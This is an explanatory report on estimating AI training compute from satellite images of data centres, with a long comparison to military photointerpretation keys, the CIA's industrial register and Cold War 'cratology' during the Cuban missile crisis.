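# Estimating frontier AI training compute from satellite imagery: what military photointerpretation offers and where it falls short

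## What training compute is and why outsiders want to measure it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Training on that scale needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them, with their cooling plant and power supply, are large enough to photograph from orbit. Estimating training compute from satellite imagery means working back from such photographs to the number of operations. Military analysts have long done something similar, identifying a factory, a base or a crate by comparing a new picture with a catalogue of known examples.

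### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives typical values for each. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation, the share of that peak a training run achieves, is usually between 20% and 60%, because a chip is idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or earlier steps of the calculation finish. The largest runs mostly last two to four months. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^25 operations in thirty days.

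Chips differ in speed, and the same chip runs faster on numbers with fewer bits, so comparisons between sites need a common unit. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, puts this at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in its *Methodology*. It uses the 8-bit figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs (those for the most advanced models) now use 8-bit numbers. In 2025, however, Erben and colleagues still described 16-bit as the industry standard. An outsider who assumes the wrong format introduces a factor-of-two error, separate from any error in reading the images.

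Developers can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. The parameter method and the chip method usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. But many developers keep parameter and token counts secret, and neither count leaves any trace outside the building. Estimates from imagery start with the chips because the power they need and the heat they give off do leave traces outside.

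It is less clear which computation to count than the formula suggests. The EU's AI Act counts computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release, which includes work beyond the main training phase. DeepSeek, for example, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. Chips also repeat some operations on purpose, because recomputing a result can be more efficient than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and both figures can be accurate if the declaration leaves out the repeated operations.

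### Who wants an outside figure

Regulators adopted training compute as a measure because it roughly tracks what models can do and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year. Critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker object that the link to capability is unreliable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues partly agree, because better algorithms get more from each operation and some newer models gain much of their ability from computation done while answering, which training compute doesn't include. They still recommend using training compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. A rough proxy is good enough for that purpose, and a rough estimate by outsiders can be useful too.

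A regulator worries that a developer may understate its training compute or not declare it. At present, the regulator largely has to take the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

Treaty partners would face the same problem with less trust and no power to demand documents. Under proposals for verifying an AI treaty, a state declares how it has used its chips, and the other side compares the total declared use with everything the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the ideal as declared use that accounts for 100% of the total; if the unexplained remainder is small enough, it leaves no room for a large secret training run. The comparison only works if the other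 side knows how many chips there are, which outside observation could help establish. Such treaties remain proposals, though governments have begun to discuss the institutions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian proposal to create a global AI safety monitor, which another 20 countries have signed. The United States opposes international regulation.

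Rival states want estimates, with or without a treaty, to judge how far ahead or behind they are. They can use national technical means, a state's own ways of monitoring others from outside their territory, of which satellites are the best known. Independent researchers use commercial satellite images, partly because company announcements are a poor guide to what has been built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork was still only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but anyone who relied on the press release would have misjudged the schedule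 by months.

### What the law asks developers to declare

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the law consolidated on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and there is pressure to do so. Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

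*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition or will meet it. The Commission publishes a list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and can add a model that nobody has reported.

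A wider documentation duty requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's computational resources, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and to give these records to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. European Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 FLOP, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The guidelines also accept compute estimates with a 30% error margin, so even the official figure for a training run may be off by that much. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

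These declarations are less useful to someone with a satellite picture because the required records don't include the chips' location. The records also go to officials, and the public sees a compute figure only if the developer releases one. In the rest of this report, a declared training run is one whose compute, and perhaps its place and dates, the developer has stated to a regulator, a treaty partner or the public.

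In the United States the threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, not to declare a FLOP total. The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 federal executive order, which also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Those reports would have given the US government a list of sites, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

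### What satellites record

Most satellite pictures come from electro-optical sensors, which record reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths. The images look like ordinary photographs taken from above. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, so a data hall 300 metres long spans thirty pixels, which is enough to see when builders clear the land or finish the roof. At 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify substations, generators and cooling plant. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres, which is very high resolution for a commercial satellite.

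Detailed satellite images cost money. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Older images are often free on Google Earth, but the user cannot choose the date. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days. Commercial operators can return more often and will point a satellite at a chosen site for a fee. On cloudy days, electro-optical sensors record only the cloud.

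Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, day or night, and could in principle detect warm roofs and working chillers. Their images are much coarser than optical ones. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which is unusually sharp for a thermal satellite. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and in darkness, but their images take more skill to read. No optical, thermal or radar satellite can see through a roof to count chips.

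### From picture to training run

An estimate therefore has to go from the picture to an identified object, then to power, chips, activity and finally a training run.

The analyst begins by deciding what the building is. A long, pale, flat-roofed hall might be a warehouse, but rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation next to it point to a data centre. Military analysts make this decision with an interpretation key, a reference guide that shows what a type of object looks like from above and how to tell it from similar ones. The method suits AI data centres because they produce a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack.

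The size and number of the cooling units then give an estimate of IT power, the electricity a data centre can supply to its computing equipment. Total facility power capacity also includes cooling and other overheads, and dividing it by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as having two buildings in operation in March 2026, with 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts in total, which gives a peak PUE of 1.4.

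The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. For Abilene in March, this came to about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts often guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that chip type, chip quantity and power consumption are all hard to extract from imagery. The Federation of American Scientists replies that pictures still support broad estimates of capacity. They can both be right, since a broad estimate doesn't require an exact count of each type of chip.

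The estimate so far is of a site's capacity, the most it could compute, rather than its activity, what it is computing at a given time. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a peak of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or half idle. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average. Even an analyst who knew a site's exact power use would not know from that how much of the work was training.

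To estimate the compute used in a particular training run from activity at a site, an outsider has to know who was using the chips, how many they used, for how long and at what utilisation. Across the usual range for utilisation alone, the highest estimate is three times the lowest. Identifying the user can be harder still. Epoch AI names an AI lab for 71 of the 96 sites in its database and labels each entry confident, likely or speculative. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the contracts that set out who gets which part of a site are often secret.

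## How military analysts catalogue factories and bases

Military photointerpreters, who identify objects in pictures taken from above, use two kinds of reference catalogue to decide what a building is. Interpretation keys cover types of plant, such as cement works or aluminium smelters. A site register has an entry for each factory or base, containing whatever analysts have learned about it. An interpreter might use a key to identify an unfamiliar plant as a smelter, then find in the register a report from a prisoner of war who had worked there.

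### Keys to types of plant

American interpreters in the Second World War had to recognise German and Japanese industries they had never seen from the ground, often after only a few weeks of training. The intelligence staff of the US Army Air Forces published the first of the *Photo Industrial Studies*, on nitrogen plants, in 1943. Later studies covered coke and steel, petroleum, aluminium, explosives and shipbuilding. The CIA's *Basic Course in the Use of Aerial Photographs for Intelligence Purposes*, a training manual from about 1950, refers readers to nine of them. Interpreters still used some for basic reference when Bigelow (1963) reviewed the field in *Photographic Interpretation Keys*. Bigelow knew the subject well and had a stake in it, having spent four years on a US Forest Service project that produced keys for the Air Force.

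The CIA course reprints chapters from another wartime manual, dated April 1944, and the one on aluminium shows what a key contains. A smelter has a row of long, narrow buildings called pot rooms, where an electric current separates the metal from its oxide. The building that converts the incoming current stands across one end of the row, and silos for the oxide stand at the other. A transformer yard or generator building is close by. According to the chapter, a smelter needs all this electrical equipment because producing a pound of aluminium takes 10 to 12 kilowatt-hours. The CIA's own instructions use the same fact as a check, and say that analysts should make sure a site has an adequate source of power before identifying it as an aluminium factory.

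Interpreters in the field needed something more portable, so in April 1944 the Army Air Forces and the Navy issued a general *Photographic Interpretation Handbook*, which libraries list under US Department of Defense (1944). It combined technical data with recognition aids for ships, aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants, including steelworks and sewage treatment plants.

Interpreters rarely called such references "keys" before 1946. They took the word from botany, where a key is a table of features used to identify a plant. *Report of Commission VII* (Colwell, Bradshaw, Smith and colleagues, 1952) includes a definition proposed by a committee of the US armed services, which describes a key as reference material that helps an interpreter identify objects quickly and accurately and judge their significance. Ideally, a key combines a collection of captioned photographs with a description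 in words or diagrams. The three services' joint handbook of 1954 gives a very similar definition. The definition is broad enough to include a set of punched cards, or an essay with no pictures.

After the war, most of the effort went into keys to vegetation and landforms, until the Korean War revived demand for military keys. The Air Force produced more keys in 1959 than in any other year, and by 1963 more than 200 existed, not counting interpreters' private files. The Army later turned the industrial material into training courses. *Analyze Processing Industries on Aerial Imagery* covers plants as different as lead smelters, sugar-beet refineries and sawmills, and has an appendix on individual components such as vents, kilns and conveyors. *Identification Features of Industries in General* begins with the features that nearly all major industrial sites share: a fuel reserve or an electrical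 supply, a source of water, and somewhere to treat waste.

### The CIA's register of foreign plants

The best-documented American site register from this period began as the Industrial Card File. The CIA's *Transfer of Industrial Card File (ICF) from Office of Operations* (1947) deals with moving the file to the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. The file became the Industrial Register, which a CIA guide to its reference services describes as a source of information on foreign industrial plants, companies and industries. A separate Graphics Register supplied photographs and film. Staff kept the industrial information on standard-size cards and sent copies to several other agencies. American forces in Austria and elsewhere in Europe sent some of the information on larger sheets, which clerks could trim to fit the files.

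Keeping the register up to date was harder than setting it up. The CIA's *Ad Hoc Committee on Industrial Card File* (1948) names a shortage of staff as the main problem. The register was behind on routine processing and had not begun to study commercial installations. It also tried to meet the slightly different needs of each agency that received the cards. According to the CIA's *Industrial Register Cards (ICF)* (1949), by May 1949 the Army and the Air Force had refused to agree to a proposal about the cards, probably because of the backlog, and the CIA postponed the proposal until its staff had cleared the backlog.

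The Industrial Register had its own machine section from 1947, according to the CIA's *Machine Division*, a history of the agency's data-processing unit. *Machine Division References* (1974) cites a July 1958 memo about merging the register's machine operations with that unit. A later CIA guide, bearing the name of Marshall Carter, deputy director from 1962 to 1965, lists a Biographic Register and a Graphics Register but no industrial one. By then the Industrial Register apparently no longer existed as a separate service.

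The accuracy of a register entry also depends on the reports behind it. The CIA course warns that a photograph will commonly show six buildings where a witness reported two, or four chimneys where the witness remembered one. Some witnesses know where a plant is but not what it makes, while others describe the buildings badly but know exactly which process went on inside. The course therefore teaches analysts to check the reports against photographs and correct them, and to draw on the reports when working out what the photographs show. It gives similar advice about annotated target maps, which can help identify neighbouring plants but may contain outdated information.

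### Building a key and working through it

*A Preferred Approach to the Military Photo Interpretation of Industries* (Bigelow, 1955) describes how to make a key for people who are not industrial experts. The intended user was a wartime interpreter with brief general training, few reference books and very little time, perhaps working in a cramped space on an aircraft carrier.

The compiler first collects good photographs of every type of industry in the region, including rare ones and those of no military interest, which the user has to be able to rule out. Another speaker at the meeting where Bigelow presented his paper gave an example from the Navy's interpretation school. After six weeks on the major industries, students had to identify a Scott tissue factory in their final examination. It was a very important-looking plant on a river, and they gave all kinds of answers.

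Each example then needs a confirmed identification. Where the compiler cannot get one, the caption should say "possible" or "probable", because a single mistake about an important industry could discredit the whole key. The compiler also takes measurements so the text can give dimensions instead of phrases like "medium-sized storage tanks".

The next step is to make a checklist. Bigelow suggests listing in columns every feature that might help with recognition, such as distillation towers, conveyor belts, silos, rail spurs and types of roof, and marking which industries have each one. A few features are enough by themselves to identify what a site does. A dry dock always means that a site can build or repair ships, and a row of tall stoves beside a blast furnace means that it makes iron. Analysts call a feature that reliably goes with one activity a signature. Most industries lack one, so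 the interpreter has to combine several features.

Bigelow's example is a flour mill near a cement works, in a country where both may have built-in storage silos:

| Feature | Cement works | Flour mill |
|---|---|---|
| Storage silos | May be visible | May be visible |
| Limestone and the quarry it comes from | Yes | No |
| Rotary kiln (a long, sloping, turning furnace) | Yes, in the open or under cover | No |
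| Central building several times taller than anything at the cement works | No | Probably |

Interpreters can tell these two plants apart by the quarry, the kiln and the tall building, but not by the silos, which may be the first thing they notice.

Bigelow preferred to arrange such comparisons as a dichotomous key, a series of paired descriptions in which each choice eliminates some of the remaining possibilities. The user starts with industry as a whole, chooses a broad group such as chemical production or assembly, and continues down to a particular type of plant. A small part of such a key, combining Bigelow's example with the 1944 chapter on cement, might read:

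1. The plant has silos and no kiln, quarry or limestone, and one central building is far taller than the rest: flour mill. The plant has a kiln and a supply of limestone: go to 2.
2. There are large round tanks in which machinery stirs a wet paste of ground rock: cement works. There are no such tanks: lime plant.

Both steps depend partly on the absence of features, which is a weakness of the method. According to the CIA course, the most difficult point in all photointerpretation is negative evidence, or being able to state that something is not there. From 10,000 or 20,000 feet, a rail spur can be invisible and separate buildings can seem to merge. Yet many useful distinctions depend on negative evidence. The 1944 chapters distinguish a synthetic rubber plant from a synthetic oil plant by its lack of a large tank farm, and an ammunition dump from an explosives factory by its lack of a power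 house.

As a safeguard, the CIA's course asks analysts to check twelve points before deciding what a site is, even when they think they already know. The points include boundaries, buildings, chimneys, traffic, storage, utilities, defences and housing for workers. Some industries "mimic" others, as soda-ash plants do cement works, and the course adds that a half-built roller coaster can also cause confusion. It warns particularly against narrow expertise. Analysts interested only in coke ovens will find them where there are none, because they don't know how many other things look similar.

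### What makes an industry recognisable

Paul Maynard, who managed a commercial research firm in Washington, took a step back and considered when an industrial key can work at all. Maynard (1955), in *Validity of PI Keys in the Interpretation of Industry*, set four conditions:

1. The photographs that interpreters expect to have must show separate objects that they can see and describe.
2. Each kind of object must have a fairly constant function, so that an interpreter who recognises it can assume what it does.
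3. The compiler must be able to arrange the examples so that a user can easily compare an unknown object with them.
4. The visible objects must represent enough of the whole operation to provide useful information.

Maynard thought industry met the first condition largely for economic reasons. Mass production needs either big equipment or many small units working together, so important plants tend to be large. Buildings are also expensive, so companies tend to fit them to the machinery. Enclosing a whole oil refinery would not be economical and might not be technically possible, so much of its equipment stands outside.

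The second condition is more doubtful. Maynard argued that engineers solve the same problem in much the same way everywhere, since "the oxygen molecule is the same in India or in Canada", and that old equipment was the main complication. According to the CIA course, however, even the most recognisable industries vary between countries with the available land, raw materials, transport and labour, and American plants often look very different from Asian or European ones that use the same process. The two accounts are compatible, because Maynard was writing mostly about individual pieces of equipment and the CIA about whole plants. But a key that relies on layout will work less well in other countries than one that relies on components.

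Maynard also sorted what an interpreter sees into three classes by how much it reveals. "Triple-threat" images, such as blast furnaces, coke ovens and shipbuilding ways, reveal the raw material, the process and the product. "Single-threat" images usually reveal only one process or function, and they include most recognisable industrial equipment, such as tanks, chimneys, vents and conveyors. The last class consists mainly of buildings, which reveal only how much space they enclose. An interpreter can measure them to put an upper limit on a plant's floor space, a figure analysts also used to estimate output. An AI data centre has no triple-threat feature. Its cooling units and generators each reveal a function, and its halls reveal only enclosed space.

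These classes explain why Maynard expected keys to work better for some tasks than others. He thought they would be most useful for identifying processes and general functions, which would allow a quick and fairly accurate inventory of an area's industrial potential. They would help little in telling one production line from another at the same chemical plant. An interpreter tracing the complete flow of materials could use keys to identify certain points, but would have to work out much of the rest without them.

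Maynard gave an estimate for only the easiest task, separating industrial sites from other uses of land. He thought relatively untrained people with a key should be able to do this. The 1947 census counted 240,881 industrial establishments in the United States, and he estimated that interpreters could recognise at least 10% of them, or about 24,000, as industrial. Those plants employed 75% of the country's manufacturing workers and about 90% of the workers in militarily important industries.

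The estimate is encouraging for anyone who cares mainly about the largest sites, because missing nine plants in ten would leave out only a quarter of the workforce. But it was Maynard's judgement, not the result of a trial, and analysts who recognise that a site is industrial may still not know what it makes.

### How well keys performed

A trial would have needed a way to score interpreters' work. In the discussion printed just before Maynard's paper, a Dr Young proposed deciding what information a report ought to contain, and then measuring how much of it interpreters supplied with and without a key. In his invented example, a key raised that share from 60% to 70%. This would measure how much interpreters reported, but someone would still have to check how much of the extra information was correct.

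*Quantitative Evaluation of Photo Interpretation Keys*, a 1957 Broadview Research Corporation study by DeLancie and three co-authors, compared dichotomous keys with "integrated-selective" ones, in which the user looks through grouped examples for the closest match. According to Bigelow's 1963 review, the study found the two formats equally valuable and especially useful for training inexperienced people, and stressed the need for good organisation. The result weakens Bigelow's earlier preference for the dichotomous format. It is less informative about whether keys work, since both formats could be equally bad, and Bigelow's summary has no scores or comparison with interpreters who had no key. Broadview was also a prominent producer of military keys under government contract, which is a reason to see the figures before relying on its favourable verdict.

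Chisnell and Cole's *Industrial Components* (1958) is more relevant to identifying factories because its key is built around the parts of industrial plants. Bigelow cites it for the view that people with little experience of a subject can use a logically organised key quickly and effectively, but again he gives no error rate or test score. Some other specialists held that experts should write keys for other experts. Bigelow explained that they had different subjects in mind. Reading soil conditions from a photograph requires an engineer's knowledge of what may lie under the surface, whereas guns and warships are standardised objects that a student can learn to recognise from pictures.

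Bigelow studied more than fifty military keys and interviewed supervisors, who told him that many interpreters still used keys frequently. Frequent use suggests that interpreters found keys helpful, but it doesn't show how often they reached the right answer, and Bigelow's review contains no success rate that an analyst of data centres could use. The Army continued to investigate the question during the Vietnam War, when Martinek, Hilligoss and Herrington (1972) reported on a more specialised key in *Effectiveness of an error key for image interpretation in Vietnam*.

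### What a key cannot settle

By 1963 interpreters and equipment designers complained about keys so often that Bigelow answered them point by point. An Army colonel had said in 1960 that a complete set of keys would fill a truck and trailer. Bigelow replied that an interpreter needed only the key for one region and a few on particular subjects. He thought some of the other complaints were fair. Many keys were badly organised, and some had bindings that got in the way of the stereoscope, the viewer that turns two overlapping photographs into a three-dimensional image. He recommended ring binders. Early printing had also lost so much detail that captions sometimes described what the reader would have seen on the original photograph, but newer methods kept an estimated 95% or more of the detail.

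Obsolescence was a more serious problem. Keys to Japanese military equipment lost their value almost as soon as the war ended. Factories change more slowly, but the 1944 chapter's rule for telling cement works from lime works is now unreliable. Most modern cement plants process their raw material dry and have no tanks of wet paste, so an interpreter who followed the rule would mistake many of them for lime plants. Bigelow wanted keys to show a site at every stage from clearing the ground to abandonment. He also expected keys to be stored on computers, and staff to regularly remove old examples and add new ones that interpreters sent in from the field. A key maintained this way would have been much more like a site register and, like a register, would have needed permanent staff.

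The last complaint was that keys seldom gave a complete answer, and Bigelow replied that they weren't designed to. He quoted another specialist, R. E. Frost, who wrote in 1952 that a key helps to identify objects and analyse patterns but "does not interpret". Bigelow illustrated the difference with a driver who sees a rubber ball bounce into the road and brakes, expecting a child to follow. The driver has to recognise the ball and also know that children chase balls. Similarly, a military interpreter needs to know the area and the other intelligence about it.

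Even an interpreter with that knowledge sometimes cannot tell what a building is used for, because too many activities could take place behind the same exterior. According to the 1944 chapters in the CIA course, interpreters can usually recognise plants that assemble vehicles, aircraft, aircraft engines, ships or ammunition, but can rarely locate other assembly plants without precise information from the ground. Even in shipbuilding, they can follow a submarine's progress only if the slipway is not completely roofed. A factory can also change its product without changing its appearance. The course gives the example of a switch from gun stocks to furniture.

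Bigelow considered identifying the business inside a building the hardest part of industrial interpretation. Many of New England's old textile mills had gone out of business, and smaller companies had moved in to make anything from collar buttons to shoe horns. He said that often the only way to identify them was to read the sign outside. A data centre that rents its computers to other companies poses much the same problem.

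His solution was for keys to group light assembly plants that looked alike in a "miscellaneous" class and describe in the text what they might be able to produce. He thought this was justified because a peacetime factory could quickly switch to making weapons or their parts without changing the outside of its buildings. An interpreter who reached the miscellaneous class would need more photographs, preferably at a scale of 1:3,000 or larger, on which one centimetre covers no more than 30 metres of ground. Some heavy industries were recognisable at 1:30,000. Even with the larger-scale photographs, identifying a light assembly plant might depend on the aircraft passing over while finished goods, such as machine guns, were outside waiting for shipment.

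## Identifying cargo from its crates

Interpreters who cannot tell what a factory makes can sometimes work it out from the crates that leave it. Large weapons often travel partly dismantled in wooden crates, and a crate for an aircraft fuselage differs in size and shape from one for a patrol boat. American analysts called the study of such crates "cratology". *Cratology* (Lewis, 2006) quotes a CIA glossary's definition, which is based on the idea that a crate's size and configuration often indicate its contents.

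The method is best known for its use just before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union was sending Cuba large quantities of arms by sea. The US National Security Agency had been intercepting messages about Soviet ships bound for Havana since late 1960, but the cargo manifests were blank. Analysts could instead measure the crates in photographs of the ships' decks. Thaxter Goodell, a CIA analyst, described the results in "Cratology Pays Off", a 1964 article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

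### From a photograph to a named cargo

An aircraft first had to find and photograph the ship at sea. An analyst could then measure the crates against something of known size in the same picture, such as the ship. If a ship 150 metres long measures 300 millimetres on the print, each millimetre represents half a metre, and a crate that measures 30 millimetres is about 15 metres long. The analyst also had to correct for the camera's angle and for the crate's position on the deck.

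Analysts then compared the crate with earlier ones whose contents they already knew, much as an interpreter compares a factory with the examples in an interpretation key. They did most of this work at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which the CIA ran jointly with military intelligence. NPIC's later reports identified crates by aircraft type and part. *Aircraft Shipping Crates Latakia Port Facilities, Syria* (1974) lists two crates for Fitter fuselages, two for Fitter wings, one for Fitter components and five for Fishbed fuselages, which were also labelled "Boatnose". Fitter and Fishbed were NATO's names for a Sukhoi attack aircraft and the MiG-21 fighter. Analysts could infer from the crates alone that seven aircraft were passing through the port, provided all the crates were full.

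As in an industrial key, the earlier examples need confirmed identifications. An analyst can confirm what a type of crate holds by seeing such crates arrive at an airfield and assembled aircraft appear there later, or by photographing a crate while it is open. The packaging could also change: in July 1975, CIA's one-page notice *Modified HIND-A Fuselage Shipping Container* (1975) alerted interpreters to a new version of the container for a Soviet attack helicopter.

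Finally, the analyst had to rule out other contents. The National Security Archive has published a September 1962 photograph of crates that NPIC judged to hold Komar guided-missile patrol boats, along with a briefing version that has a picture of a Komar superimposed on one crate. The overlay shows only that the boat would fit. To conclude that the crate held a Komar, analysts also needed reason to think that the Soviet Union shipped nothing else of that size in the same kind of crate.

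NPIC's wording varied with the strength of the match. The title of NPIC's *Probable Fitter Aircraft Shipping Crates Tiaz Airfield, Syria* (1967) uses the same "probable" that Bigelow wanted in the captions of industrial keys. Improvised packaging gave analysts less evidence. NPIC's *Deck Cargo Aboard the Soviet Merchant Ship* (1963), about a vessel bound for Cuba, describes six crude wooden structures as "presumably" covering deck cargo.

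### Ten crates on the Kasimov

On 28 September 1962, American surveillance photographed the Soviet freighter Kasimov on its way to Cuba with ten crates on its deck. The pictures reached CIA headquarters on 10 October. Goodell, quoted by Lewis, calls this cratology's moment of truth and writes that the crates "could only be for IL-28 bombers", which were twin-engined light jet bombers. According to Clark (2021), NPIC's analysts recognised the crates quickly because IL-28 fuselages were shipped in identical ones.

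The type of aircraft mattered for policy. Clark explains that offensive weapons in Cuba might call for military action, while purely defensive ones were a problem for Washington but did not. A bomber was harder to describe as defensive than the anti-aircraft missiles and fighters that had arrived earlier.

Later evidence supports the identification. The CIA's November 1962 memorandum *Recent Cuban Developments* reports IL-28s at two Cuban airfields, San Julian and Holguin, on the basis of low-altitude photographs. On 5 December, after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw the bombers, the Kasimov left Cuba with 15 of them. The crew of an American patrol plane asked the captain to open the packing for photography, and he did. The analysts clearly identified the right aircraft, although this evidence doesn't prove what each of the ten crates held in September.

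It is harder to say how much difference the crates made. Goodell says they helped bring about the U-2 spy plane flight of 14 October, which took the first photographs of the ballistic missile sites, but he also says that persistent reports of medium-range missiles on the island came first. A pre-crisis American intelligence estimate had already said the Soviet Union might send a token number of IL-28s, so the crates alone did not contradict what Washington expected. Goodell was also writing for his own agency's journal, under a title that announced a success. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives more weight to the combination of sources, including agents, refugees and intercepted communications.

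The pictures also took twelve days to reach headquarters, by which time the Kasimov's cargo could have been ashore. Analysts could work much faster when the matter was urgent. Michael Dobbs's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, in Smithsonian Magazine, describes a low-level flight over a missile site at midday on 23 October. Half a dozen interpreters went through about 3,000 feet of film overnight, and President Kennedy saw the results at ten the next morning.

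The Kasimov was a nearly ideal case for the method. The crates were distinctive, they stood on deck where a camera could photograph them, and analysts had earlier examples with known contents. The more important Soviet cargoes lacked at least one of these advantages.

### Missiles below deck

The medium-range ballistic missiles travelled to Cuba in the holds of Soviet ships. They were large and distinctive, and analysts could recognise their packaging once it was in the open. Anson's *Photo Interpretation and the Cuban Crisis* reproduces the US government's captioned photographs of the launch sites. One photograph, of the Sagua La Grande site on 17 October, shows a missile container 63 feet (about 19 metres) long between two buildings, according to its caption. A container that size on a ship's deck would have attracted attention in September.

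Analysts did have an indirect clue. Clark notes that American surveillance detected the freighter Poltava heading for Cuba on 15 September, and that the Soviet Union was known to deliver ballistic missiles in ships with large hatches like the Poltava's. But large hatches are useful for any long or bulky cargo, including timber, so analysts needed other evidence to know what was in the hold.

Four days after the Poltava sighting, the US intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate of the military build-up in Cuba. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the board that drafted the estimate, examines why it missed the missile deployment. The missiles were arriving at about the time of the estimate. A CIA chronology in *On the Trail of the Alexandrovsk* (Anderson) puts the first known delivery of a medium-range missile to a launch site in late September. At least one missile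 had therefore been in Cuba for more than a week when headquarters identified the bomber crates on 10 October.

The Soviet Union had taken great care to conceal the operation. In a separate article, Heitchue (2022) describes how officials carried the plans by hand and did not mention the deployments even in coded messages. They named the operation Anadyr, after a town in north-eastern Siberia, to suggest an exercise in the Arctic. The bomber crates on the Kasimov were an exception.

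On the return voyage, the missile equipment travelled on deck. According to the CIA's November memorandum, the Soviet Union had assigned nine ships to remove the missiles and associated equipment. All nine were at sea, and US naval forces had verified the deck cargoes of seven. An early sighting of an eighth, the Ivan Polzunov, indicated that it was carrying at least five missile transporters under canvas. The Americans could check the withdrawal much more easily than the delivery because the Soviet Union now wanted them to see what was leaving.

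### A ship that analysts missed

American aircraft photographed about three out of every four ships going to Cuba, according to Anderson. They missed the Alexandrovsk on its way in, and analysts began investigating it only in January 1963, when photographs from early October had just reached Washington. One showed this civilian cargo ship at Guba Okolnaya, a guarded submarine-missile base in the Soviet Arctic. Analysts went back through several years of pictures of the base and found no other merchant ship there.

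They then re-examined the photographs of ships bound for Cuba and did not find the Alexandrovsk, but it was among the pictures of ships going home. A naval aircraft had photographed it in the Atlantic on 10 November, travelling light and fast, with six vans on deck of a type analysts associated with missile nose cones. Another photograph showed it back at Guba Okolnaya on 23 November with the vans still on board.

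The analysts suspected that the Alexandrovsk had taken nuclear warheads to Cuba. Guba Okolnaya probably stored warheads, and a ship from the Arctic could avoid the Danish and Turkish straits, where the Soviet Union might have feared that others would check its cargo for radioactivity. The ship may also have approached Cuba by an unusual southerly route. After three months' work, Anderson concluded that it "may have carried" warheads and that probably nobody would ever know for certain. The analysts had also rechecked whether the "nose cone vans" were nose cone vans, and concluded, with qualifications, that they were.

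### The warheads at Bejucal

Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads for the 36 medium-range missiles were, because the missiles were useless without them. Photographs showed facilities for storing and handling warheads, but Anderson says the photographs could neither establish nor rule out that the warheads were there. By the second week of the crisis, interpreters had concluded that the warheads were probably near the port of Mariel. Dobbs later studied the original film and interviewed former Soviet officers, and found that the Soviets had stored the warheads about 20 miles away, near Bejucal.

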